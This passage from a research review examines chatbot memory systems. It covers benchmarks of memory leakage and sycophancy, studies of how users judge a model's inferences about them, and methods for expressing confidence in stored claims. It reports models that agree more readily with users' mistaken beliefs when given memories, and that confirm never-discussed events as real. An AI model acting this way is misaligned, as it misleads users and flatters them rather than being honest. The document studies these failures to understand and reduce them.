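These results look much worse than those for PersistBench's swapped lists, partly because OP-Bench marks down any unnecessary personal remark, whereas PersistBench doesn't count minor, harmless ones as failures. Hu and colleagues also found that the memory software returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant, and that the model often failed to ignore them.

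Adding memory lowered OP-Bench scores by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models and memory packages. But more than half of the questions test whether a model gives similar answers to different questions about the same interest. Some repetition is natural when a user's tastes don't change, so the overall drop is less informative than the results for unrelated questions.

One part of OP-Bench shows how memory can encourage false claims about a user. Hu and colleagues asked about events that had never come up in the conversations. Without memory software, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 for resisting these false memories. With it, the model scored between 22 and 27 and often agreed that the events had happened. A model without memory can truthfully reply that it has no record of past conversations, whereas one with memory has to detect that a particular event is missing from its record.

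### Agreement with stored beliefs

The 97.8% median for sycophancy in PersistBench is harder to interpret than the leakage rate. In one case, the user believes that the angles between planets at two people's births determine whether they are compatible, and is writing a book to argue this. The user asks which signs of conflict a chapter about two partners should explain. Models that answered with astrology failed. But the chapter is presumably for the user's book, so the user may need an answer about astrology, even though astrology is false.

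Memory makes models more agreeable. Five models failed far more of the sycophancy cases with memories than without them, though even without memories they failed about 30% on average. Some of that 30% may come from errors by the judge, which could see the user's beliefs even when the model couldn't.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used questions with agreed answers. They took 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each, they simulated a conversation in which the user expresses a mistaken belief that would lead to the wrong answer. They then asked the question itself, giving the model either the whole conversation or only what a memory package had saved from it. Their measure covers questions that the model answers correctly without any context:

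sycophancy rate = (correct answers that change to the user's wrong answer) / (all answers that were correct without context)

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect was small on facts but very large on moral dilemmas, where it appeared in more than one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with mem0. A model may treat a stored moral view as a guide to how the user wants moral questions answered, which would make less sense for a question about chemistry.

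The main cause was that the software left out many of the assistant's replies, which often challenged the user's mistake. Mem0 mostly saved the user's side, so making the assistant more critical changed little. The moral sycophancy rate with mem0 was 43.7% after a supportive assistant and 42.1% after a critical one. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's replies, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with mem0 fell to 6.9%. A chatbot's correction may therefore have little effect on later conversations unless the user explicitly agrees with it.

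Bensal and colleagues replaced the memories with summaries of about the same length that recorded what both sides had said. The moral sycophancy rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, so shortening the conversation was not in itself the problem. Accuracy on a separate test of recall rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might be mistaken opinions lowered the sycophancy rate less, to 26.5%.

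They also tried relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that mem0 would save them. This cut the rate to 20.3%, but mem0 then tended to record the mistake and its correction as a single contradictory belief held by the user. A developer who tested only the answers would see them improve and miss the new misattribution, which made the memory less accurate.

### Filtering out irrelevant memories

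Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by giving models only the memories whose similarity in meaning to the question was above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Similarity is a poor guide to relevance. A nut allergy matters to someone who wants a cake recipe, although the memory and the request have little in common. Kevin's rent has more in common with a question about safety nets, but it doesn't belong in the answer. PersistBench probably overstates how many useful memories a similarity threshold would block, because the instructions for writing its helpful-memory cases called for different vocabulary in the memory and the question, such as "pooch" in one and "canine" in the other.

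Using a model to judge relevance can do less damage. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a small model choose which memories to pass on, average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every memory and changed only the layout of the list. A model sorted the memories under headings for areas of life, such as health, finance and employment. In the most successful version, it could also add up to two headings of its own. That version lowered average PersistBench leakage across seven models by 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2% to about 47%, preventing roughly one leak in six.

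The table compares the remedies. The two groups of researchers tested different sets of models, so the starting rates differ.

| Remedy | Tested by | Leakage | Missed helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
| A model chooses the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
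| Instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% → 28.1% | 23.3% → 31.6% |
| Instructions improved by automated trial and error | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% → 56.2% | 23.3% → 19.4% |
| Memories grouped by area of life | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% → 47.4% | 23.3% → 20.7% |
| Grouping, plus the instruction to ignore memories | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% → 25.4% | 23.3% → 30.7% |

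Grouping is the only remedy in the table that lowered both rates, though the drop in missed memories is small enough to be due to chance. It also takes little computation, because the system can sort the list once and then file new memories under the existing headings.

The effect of an instruction depends heavily on the model. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore memories unless strictly necessary cut its leakage from 64% to 4%, but raised the share of helpful memories it missed from 0% to 47%. The automatically improved instructions looked promising when Pulipaka and colleagues tested them on five models, mainly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well. Hannoon and colleagues tested the instructions on seven models, which did not include those two, and found that average leakage did not change.

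Grouping memories works best when each one clearly belongs to one area of life. A note that the user's father has diabetes could go under family or health, and Hannoon and colleagues found that such memories could still leak into unrelated conversations. Grouping also did little to reduce sycophancy, which fell only from 96.5% to about 95%.

Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model used them. The methods that raised OP-Bench scores most (by up to 20.0%) often made the models worse at answering questions about past conversations (by up to 8.5%). The methods that avoided this loss raised OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

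### Preferences that apply only some of the time

A memory can be about the right topic and still not suit the situation. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* in September 2026, on newer models than the other studies used. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. The user has the same preference and makes the same request in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

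In one pair of situations, the user is at a market and wants help choosing a drink. The stored preference is to drink only single-origin coffee poured by hand. In the first situation, the user's prepaid wristband has plenty of credit. In the second, it has only enough for ordinary coffee from the self-service urn. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose among four ready-made replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first and the urn coffee in the second. When it wrote its own reply to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested going to another shop later.

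| Model | Chose the right reply in both situations | Wrote replies that used the preference in both | Wrote the right reply in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
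| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Models can often identify that a preference doesn't apply when they are shown an alternative, but still follow it when they write freely. Sun and colleagues' MirageBench results suggested a similar gap for unsupported claims about users.

The rates in the last column are probably too low. Claude's answer is not obviously wrong, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer to skip the urn. Lu and colleagues also excluded between 6% and 18% of each model's pairs, partly because some replies offered two options without choosing between them, such as one for eating alone and one for company. Some of those replies may have been sensible. Even so, the memories clearly had a strong effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra's average reliance on the preference in the wrong situations was 67 with the memories and 11 without them.

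When Lu and colleagues cut the list of memories from 16 entries to the preference and four related ones, four of five models chose the preference slightly more often in the wrong situation. A filter that only compares the memory with the request can't prevent this error, because both are the same in the right and wrong situations. It would also have to check the circumstances, such as the credit left on the wristband.

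A stricter instruction, which explained that a true preference may not apply, helped somewhat. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both replies fell from 71.0% to 54.0%, and the share in which it got both replies right rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

### Learning from users when memory helps

In all these tests, researchers or models decided when a memory belonged in an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) describes a study in which 87 ChatGPT users decided instead. Each user supplied memories and recent questions from their own account. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine of the user's memories and once with none. The user then said which answer they would rather have received.

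| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The effect of memory differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. Under the middle instruction, users preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7%.

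The researchers selected the 15 questions per person, out of about 100, where memory had changed the answer most, so these figures don't measure the value of memory across all of a person's questions. Memory may have made little difference to many of the others.

Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did. Among the 291 comparisons in which users had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, a program trained to predict which answers people like, chose it 81.1% of the time when given the memories. A developer who relied on such judges could personalise a chatbot in ways that make users like it less.

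The researchers therefore built a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a person will prefer and whose scores developers can use to train a chatbot. Theirs compares the two answers on 12 features, including length, layout and the relevance of the memories. It calculates the chance that the user prefers the answer with memory as

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

where each x compares the answers on one feature, each w is a weight learned from users' choices, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

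It predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. There may be little room to improve on this, because people aren't fully consistent. When ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side for 73.9% of their earlier strong preferences.

The reward model's weights show that users preferred answers that used memories when those memories were relevant and supported the answer's assumptions. Users rated answers lower for assuming more about them than the question justified. But the two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. The researchers haven't yet trained a chatbot with the reward model, so it isn't clear whether one would learn to use memories more carefully or just to write longer answers with more headings.

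## Studies of how users judge inferences about themselves

Tests with invented users can show whether the evidence supports a claim about a user, but only real people can say whether the claim is true of them and whether they mind a chatbot making it. In 2026, Monteiro and colleagues asked their 18 ChatGPT users both questions. The participants accepted most of what a model had inferred about them and were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable.

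### How the Reflective Layer works

Users seldom see what a chatbot infers about them, so Monteiro and colleagues built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and displays them. It read up to 100 of each participant's most recent conversations, and up to four of the participant's messages from each. GPT-4.1 Mini extracted facts from the messages, and GPT-5.1, a stronger OpenAI model, drew inferences from those facts and related ones from other conversations. The tool could therefore wrongly combine facts from separate conversations, as a chatbot with memory can.

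The tool extracted 9,973 facts from 3,746 messages and made 7,395 inferences, about two per message. It linked each inference to the facts behind it, and each fact to the original message. In the diabetes example, the daughter could have opened the claim "Has diabetes" and found her question about her father's metformin.

The tool made about 411 inferences per person, too many to rate in one session, so each participant rated 12. The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added whichever of the rest it had scored as most sensitive. One person had only one inference about relationships, so participants rated 215 in total. The results therefore describe striking or sensitive inferences and don't give the accuracy of all 7,395.

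### Accuracy and comfort

Participants rated 166 of the inferences (77.2%) as accurate, were neutral about 7.0%, and considered 34 (15.8%) wrong. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards, their average self-ratings were 4.33 out of 5 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. One participant said the tool had found patterns he would have missed in his own chat logs, and compared it to a journal.

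Despite these averages, 14 of the 18 participants gave at least one inference a low comfort rating (1 or 2). Monteiro and colleagues use "misrepresentation" for wrong inferences that made people uncomfortable and "exposure" for accurate ones that did. Of the 215 inferences, 22 (10.2%) were misrepresentation and 15 (7.0%) were exposure.

If "low accuracy" means a rating of 1 or 2, as low comfort does, the figures can also show how much being wrong mattered.

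| Participant's view of the inference | Number | Uncomfortable | Share uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| Accurate | 166 | 15 | 9% |

A wrong inference was about seven times as likely as an accurate one to make someone uncomfortable. But accurate inferences were so much more common that they made up 15 of the 37 cases of discomfort. A chatbot that made only accurate inferences would therefore still make some users uncomfortable.

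### Surprise and intrusiveness

Participants also rated how intrusive each inference felt and reported whether they had expected it. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, a combination that Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner."

| Rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
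| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Users can't easily tell how a chatbot reached a surprising inference. If it mentions a debt they told it about, they may dislike that, but they know how it found out. One participant read that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier conversations. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised concerns of this kind. They asked how the system had reached its conclusion, what else it could infer, how it combined conversations and how long it would keep the result.

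Such surprises are probably common, because people are poor at predicting what a model can learn about them from their writing. Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, surveyed people in the United States about eight private attributes that a model might infer from ordinary texts. Participants struggled to predict the inferences and to reword the texts to prevent them.

Intrusiveness and discomfort are linked partly because the two ratings overlap in meaning. Participants rated an inference as intrusive if it felt like "a violation of my personal boundaries," and few people would say they were comfortable with such an inference. Surprise doesn't overlap with comfort in this way, and it predicted lower comfort even after the analysis controlled for intrusiveness. Some of that effect may come from wrong inferences, since people seldom expect a false claim about themselves.

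### Why people reject an inference

The participants gave three main examples of wrong inferences. One had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another found that the tool had given them the wrong name, based on unrelated content. A third had asked for something once, and the tool described this as an ongoing habit.

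Other participants described similar mistakes. One had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and the tool listed acting as an interest. The tool also treated class assignments as lasting research interests, and attributed messages to a participant that someone else had written on the same account. In nearly all these cases the words were in the chat but the tool did not account for why they were there, so comparing the inference with the text might not have revealed the error.

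Such errors are common in a larger set of real conversations. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract attributes from the chats of 47 people in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and of 30 simulated users from three other collections. Three paid annotators read the conversations and marked each of the 1,983 attributes as making sense, uncertain or not making sense.

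The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real. Many of the tests described earlier used simulated users, who may paste in documents, write fiction and ask for help on behalf of others less often than real people do. Those tests may therefore underestimate how often errors occur in everyday use.

The annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 attributes, about 70% of which came from the real conversations. GPT-5.4 sorted these attributes by the most likely reason for the annotators' doubt or rejection.

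| Reason | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | A request for one translation became "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt that the annotators saw did not support the attribute |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter gave the user five years of marketing experience |
| Not a lasting attribute | 6.0% | The attribute described only the task at hand |
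| Other | 3.7% | |

Two reasons account for 70% of the doubts. One is overgeneralisation, the error that turned one participant's single request into a habit. The other is illustrated by the marketing example, which closely resembles the pasted job description. These similarities make it less likely that the complaints in the smaller study came from a fault found only in the Reflective Layer.

The annotators often disagreed with one another, though. Zhang, Liu and August measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

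κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.314, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They also didn't know the people whose chats they read, so they could judge whether a request for a translation was good evidence that someone was learning French, but they couldn't know whether the person was actually learning it.

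A system can catch many of these errors before it stores them. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small program on the annotators' labels. In a test, it detected 93% of the problematic attributes, but 41% of the attributes it flagged were acceptable. They then sent flagged attributes back to the first model to revise. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. Some revised attributes may not be worth storing. "Once asked for a French translation" is a safer claim than "is learning French," but it would seldom improve a later answer.

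### Accurate inferences that people did not want

For 23 of the 166 accurate inferences, participants saw little value in the system having them. Twelve of the 18 participants objected to inferences from outside their main use of ChatGPT. One used it mostly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine questioned whether certain inferences would help the system. One of them agreed with a claim about how she planned things but couldn't see why ChatGPT would need it.

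Five participants objected because the subject was sensitive. One was uneasy about an inference from legal records that concerned gender identity, and another wanted to keep the novel part of some unpublished research private. A third read an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It brought back memories of that time, and she was startled by how much she had told OpenAI.

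In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects software made with ChatGPT, 14 people who use it for programming reviewed their saved memories. Some valued memories that helped them continue a project, but were less comfortable when personal information carried over into unrelated conversations.

Models label far more personal information as relevant than people do. Zhang, Liu and August paired 41 questions with attributes from the WildChat users, and had three annotators and five models label whether each attribute should affect the answer. Each annotator labelled about 20% of the 3,969 pairs as relevant, while the models labelled 40% to 60% as relevant. The models also agreed with one another (κ = 0.597) more than the annotators did (κ = 0.426), and agreement between models and annotators was lower still (κ = 0.300). A developer who checked one model's choices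 against another's could therefore accept choices that most people would disagree with.

In one example, the question was how a mode differs from a scale in music, and the attribute was that the user is creative. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, classified the attribute as relevant, with the explanation that a creative person might like an answer connected to composing. After training on the annotators' choices, its reasoning was that the user's personality doesn't change a basic definition.

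The training made the model more selective. In a test, most annotators agreed with 61% of the attributes it chose, up from 27% before training and compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model without this training. But the trained model found only 67% of the attributes that the annotators considered relevant, while Claude found 84%. Similarly, in PersistBench, most ways of keeping irrelevant memories out of answers also kept out some useful ones.

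Even relevant information often failed to improve the answer. Zhang, Liu and August gave five models only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, then had the annotators compare each personalised answer with a generic one. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer as equal or worse. Their average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 means no preference, so personalisation helped slightly overall. The models rated the same answers higher, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02.

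Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning. Human annotators rated answers about the same with or without such mentions, but they were judging on behalf of strangers and might have felt differently about remarks about their own lives. The 87 ChatGPT users who compared answers to their own questions also liked personalisation less than automatic judges did, so the gap between human and automatic ratings isn't only due to people judging for strangers.

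### Correction and restriction

Participants in the Reflective Layer study wanted wrong inferences to be corrected, meaning changed or withdrawn. The participant whose single request the system had treated as a habit wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." For accurate inferences that they wanted to keep private, participants preferred restriction, in which the system keeps the claim but limits who can use it and for what.

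Correcting a claim and limiting its use are poor substitutes for each other. If the store wrongly records that the daughter has diabetes, keeping the claim from advertisers won't stop the chatbot from giving her the wrong travel advice. An accurate record that her father has diabetes needs no correction, but she may want the chatbot to use it only when she asks about his care.

How much restriction people wanted depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the chatbot company using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and got something in return, which wasn't true of the others. The question named a typical use for each recipient, so the ratings can't separate objections to the recipient from objections to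 the use.

Comfort also varied with the subject of the inference. Average comfort with use by the chatbot company was 4.17 for inferences about interests and 3.11 for those about relationships. This makes it harder for a system to avoid misattribution, because it has to record whose illness or preference a fact concerns. Keeping the father's diabetes separate from his daughter's health would require a record of their relationship, the kind of information people were least comfortable letting the company use.

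Some participants also wanted information from a single task to expire when the task ended. Others objected to the system drawing a lasting conclusion from one mention. Making every inference easy to delete would not resolve this objection, because it is about how the system makes inferences.

Links to the original messages helped participants choose a remedy, because they could tell whether the tool had misunderstood something they wrote or made up a claim. But each person looked closely at only 12 inferences, in a session with a researcher. Monteiro and colleagues suggest asking users to accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it, though they recognise that frequent requests would be a burden. At the rate the tool made inferences in this study, a user would have hundreds to review.

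### When users cannot tell which memory was used

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports what 18 people in China said about chatbots' memories, mainly ChatGPT's. A doctoral student who worked on combustion said that old questions about it had come up again in unrelated coursework. Another participant complained that a chatbot kept changing code to fit the first requirement they had given, until they started again in a new environment. A third pointed out that ChatGPT showed when it updated a memory but "won't tell you which memory was used."

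A user who doesn't know which memory affected an answer can't easily tell what needs fixing. The combustion questions may have been stored correctly but used in the wrong place, in which case correcting the memory would not help. The coding problem may have had nothing to do with memory, because a model can also stick too closely to an early instruction within one conversation, and starting a new conversation would fix that too.

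The participants' beliefs about memory make their reports harder to interpret. Some thought a chatbot remembered things only within one conversation, while others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. One wasn't sure a memory function existed. All were between 19 and 27, and most were highly educated, so the confusion probably isn't limited to people with little technical knowledge. The interviews show that users have trouble tracing errors, but they provide little evidence of how often memory causes those errors.

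Participants wanted to correct mistakes and to learn what the system had inferred, and one also wanted to see how confident it was. Several wanted a say when new information replaced old. One imagined a warning icon that would show the change and ask for approval.

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) tested whether a chatbot should repeat users' own words when it refers to an earlier conversation. In the experiment, 169 people talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing their teeth. One version of the chatbot quoted what they had said the week before, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss." Another paraphrased it as "your teeth hurt," and a third referred only generally to the earlier conversation.

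People found the chatbot more engaging and intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased them. Quoting also made them more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information, although average concern stayed below the middle of the scale. The version they used made no significant difference to whether they wanted to keep using the chatbot.

In interviews with 15 of the participants, ten preferred paraphrases, five preferred quotations and none preferred the general references. Those who preferred paraphrases found them more natural, and some compared the chatbot to a friend who remembered what they had said. Some who preferred quotations didn't trust a chatbot to paraphrase them accurately.

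That distrust seems more justified now that models write their own paraphrases. Cox and colleagues wrote theirs by hand in 2023, and their software only had to choose the right one. Tests of memory software have shown that models can drop a "probably" or the name of the person concerned. Even the flossing example omits the word "sometimes." A quotation would let the user notice such a change, but Cox and colleagues' study suggests that many people would find a chatbot less pleasant to talk to if it kept quoting them.

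### Why users report fewer errors than benchmarks do

Participants considered 15.8% of the Reflective Layer's inferences wrong, whereas an average of about 42% of models' claims in MirageBench were over-inferences. One reason for the gap is that the Reflective Layer analysed an average of 208 messages per person, while MirageBench gave each model only three sentences. The tasks also differed, since the Reflective Layer only had to list inferences, while the models in MirageBench had to fill in a dating profile or a letter.

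The two figures also measure different things, because MirageBench scores the evidence for a claim, while users judge whether it is true and may not care how the model arrived at it. When ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" on weak evidence, the user might well have called the memory accurate. A lucky guess like this does no harm, but guessing in the same way will produce errors about other people. A survey of users about whom the model guessed correctly won't detect this problem.

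People may also be too ready to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, a tendency known as the Barnum effect. Some of the Reflective Layer's wording is vague enough that it could produce this effect. Most people who have worked while sick would agree with "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick," and the word "may" makes the claim almost impossible to reject.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested how readily people believe statements about themselves that seem to come from AI. The 238 participants played an investment game, then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from AI, astrology and a personality test. The researchers had prepared the predictions in advance, so they did not depend on how anyone played. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better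 than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

The flattering AI prediction had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7 for women with a bachelor's degree, the study's reference group. The unflattering version scored 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. People rated the astrology predictions 0.66 points lower than the AI ones, although the main claims were the same. They therefore gave a claim more credit when they thought AI had made it, but much less when it was unflattering.

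This probably explains only part of the high accuracy ratings in the Reflective Layer study. The tool selected half of the inferences because they were sensitive, and many of those would not have been flattering. Participants could also compare each inference with their own messages, which participants in the investment study could not do.

Other evidence suggests that people can tell a good description from a bad one, but may rate a mediocre one highly if they have nothing to compare it with. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot over several weeks, then explored a map of topics and feelings that a model had drawn from the conversations. On average, they rated the map 3.95 out of 5 for how accurately it represented their values. One participant noted that it reflected only what she had chosen to talk about, mostly her job.

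The participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their answers to a questionnaire and the other on a model's guesses at those answers. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. This shows that the model's account was usually not the best one available, though it doesn't prove that the 3.95 rating was too generous, because the map and the chart are different things.

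Yun and colleagues also had a model answer personal questions as if it were the participant. Participants rated answers based on their chats 4.83 out of 6 for sounding like them. They rated answers from a persona designed to be their opposite 2.27, so they didn't accept everything. But they still gave 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale, to answers from a persona that was not based on them at all.

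The Reflective Layer study had no such comparison. Its links to source messages may have made weak inferences more convincing, because a genuine message beside a claim can look like proof. Yun and colleagues similarly warn that a persuasive explanation can raise users' ratings without improving the model's understanding of them.

Researchers could measure this by mixing in inferences about other people and counting how many the participants accept. Suppose that users accept every true inference and a share g of the false ones. If they accept a share a in total, the share that is really true is

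t = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If a is 77.2% and g is 30% (a figure invented for illustration), t would be about 67%, so about a third of the inferences would be false. That is roughly twice the share that participants reported.

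## Ways to show how certain a remembered claim is

Users might catch more false claims about themselves if chatbots showed how well supported each claim was. They could do this with a confidence indicator, which is a word, number, label or source link. Numbers look the most exact, but it is often unclear what they measure. For example, Monteiro and colleagues' software assigned 78% confidence to "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick," a claim that already expresses uncertainty with the word "may."

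### What a confidence figure could mean

A number beside a remembered claim could be the chance that the user said it, that it is true of the user, that it is still true, or that it is relevant to the question the user just asked. These chances can differ widely for a single memory. The table gives invented numbers for the accurate memory "Father takes metformin" when the daughter in the diabetes example asks about her October flight.

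| Meaning | Chance |
|---|---|
| She said it | 100% |
| It was true in March | 98% |
| It is still true in October | 80% |
| It bears on her question about the flight | 5% |

The average of 71% makes the memory look safe to use in an answer about the flight, although the memory is almost irrelevant to the flight. Showing only the lowest figure, 5%, would make a well-supported fact look false.

Two memories can also have the same figure for different reasons. "Father takes metformin" might have 60% because the note is old, in which case the chatbot should ask whether the father still takes the drug. "Has diabetes" might have 60% because a model guessed it, in which case the chatbot should ask whether the user has diabetes.

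Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, prove a related result about outdated facts. They construct two chat histories in which the memories have the same ages and are equally similar to the user's question. In one history a newer memory has replaced an older one, and in the other it hasn't. Any score calculated only from age and similarity ranks the memories identically in both histories, so it must be wrong in at least one. The system therefore has to record separately whether each memory is still current.

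Mullick and Tüzün's system marks each memory as active, superseded, expired or retracted. It also stores a confidence value, which helps determine whether a new remark should replace an old fact. For example, "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul," but "thinking about moving to London" does not. Mullick and Tüzün wrote 516 questions to test whether systems handle such changes. Their system passed 76.9% of them, compared with 61% for mem0.

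The proof doesn't apply to a figure that a model assigns after reading the memories, because the model might detect that one fact has replaced another. But the user still wouldn't know which of the four meanings the figure had.

### Why a second conversation may add nothing

Even a figure with a clear meaning can be wrong if the system counts the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users have diabetes, and that 20% of them ask about diabetes medicine, compared with 2% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 100 have diabetes and 20 of those ask. Of the other 900, 18 ask. The chance that someone who asks has diabetes is therefore

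(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 20 / 38 = 53%

Users with diabetes are ten times as likely to ask as other users, but a system that treated everyone who asked as diabetic would still be wrong nearly half the time.

Suppose the user asks about the medicine again in a second conversation. If the system treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by ten again, from 20:18 to 200:18, and the probability rises to 92%.

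That calculation assumes that people without diabetes are no more likely to ask if they have asked before. In practice they are much more likely to. A daughter who asks about her father's tablets in March may well ask again in May, because he is still taking them. If she is as likely to ask again for him as she would be for herself, the second question doesn't help show whether she has diabetes, and the probability that she does stays at 53%.

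The wording of a question can matter more than the number of questions. If the March message includes the words "my father," a daughter without diabetes is about as likely to have written it as a daughter with diabetes. The probability that she has diabetes should then go back to about 10%, or slightly more because diabetes can run in families.

Some memory systems make the mistake that leads to the 92%. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe BeliefMem, which keeps rival conclusions about the same thing instead of choosing one. For the daughter, it could keep both "has diabetes" and "asks on behalf of a relative," each with its own value. When new evidence supports a conclusion, BeliefMem updates the value with a rule known as noisy-OR:

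new value = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − e)

where p is the stored value and e is a model's estimate of how strongly the new evidence supports the conclusion. The system caps the result at 0.99. If the March and May conversations each have a strength of 0.7, "has diabetes" reaches 0.91. A third conversation of the same strength takes it to 0.97, even if all three are about her father.

BeliefMem's settings also give any new conclusion a confidence of at least 0.7, so a guess the model rated at 0.3 is stored at 0.7. When evidence supports a rival conclusion, the old one's confidence drops to 0.25, however much support it had. That would help a user who corrects a false claim, but a misread remark could lower confidence in a true one just as quickly.

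Liao and colleagues state that the values are scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. The system ranks conclusions fairly well. In a test on long conversations, the true conclusion received the highest value in 87.7% of cases. Showing the model the rival conclusions and their values also raised its answers' score for matching the correct wording from 28.5 to 42.4 out of 100. But a system can rank conclusions correctly and still give misleading numbers, because values of 0.99 and 0.25 produce the same order as 0.6 and 0.4.

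Other systems add a fixed amount to a claim's confidence for each observation that supports it. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes one that adds 0.1, so a claim that starts at 0.5 would reach certainty after five observations. A user whose father has a long illness could easily produce that many through messages about him. The system records which observation caused each change, so a developer could discover that all five were about the father. Before raising the confidence, a safer system would estimate how likely the new message would be if the claim were false, given everything the user had already said.

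### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated system marks as 80% certain, about 80% are true. Researchers often test probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

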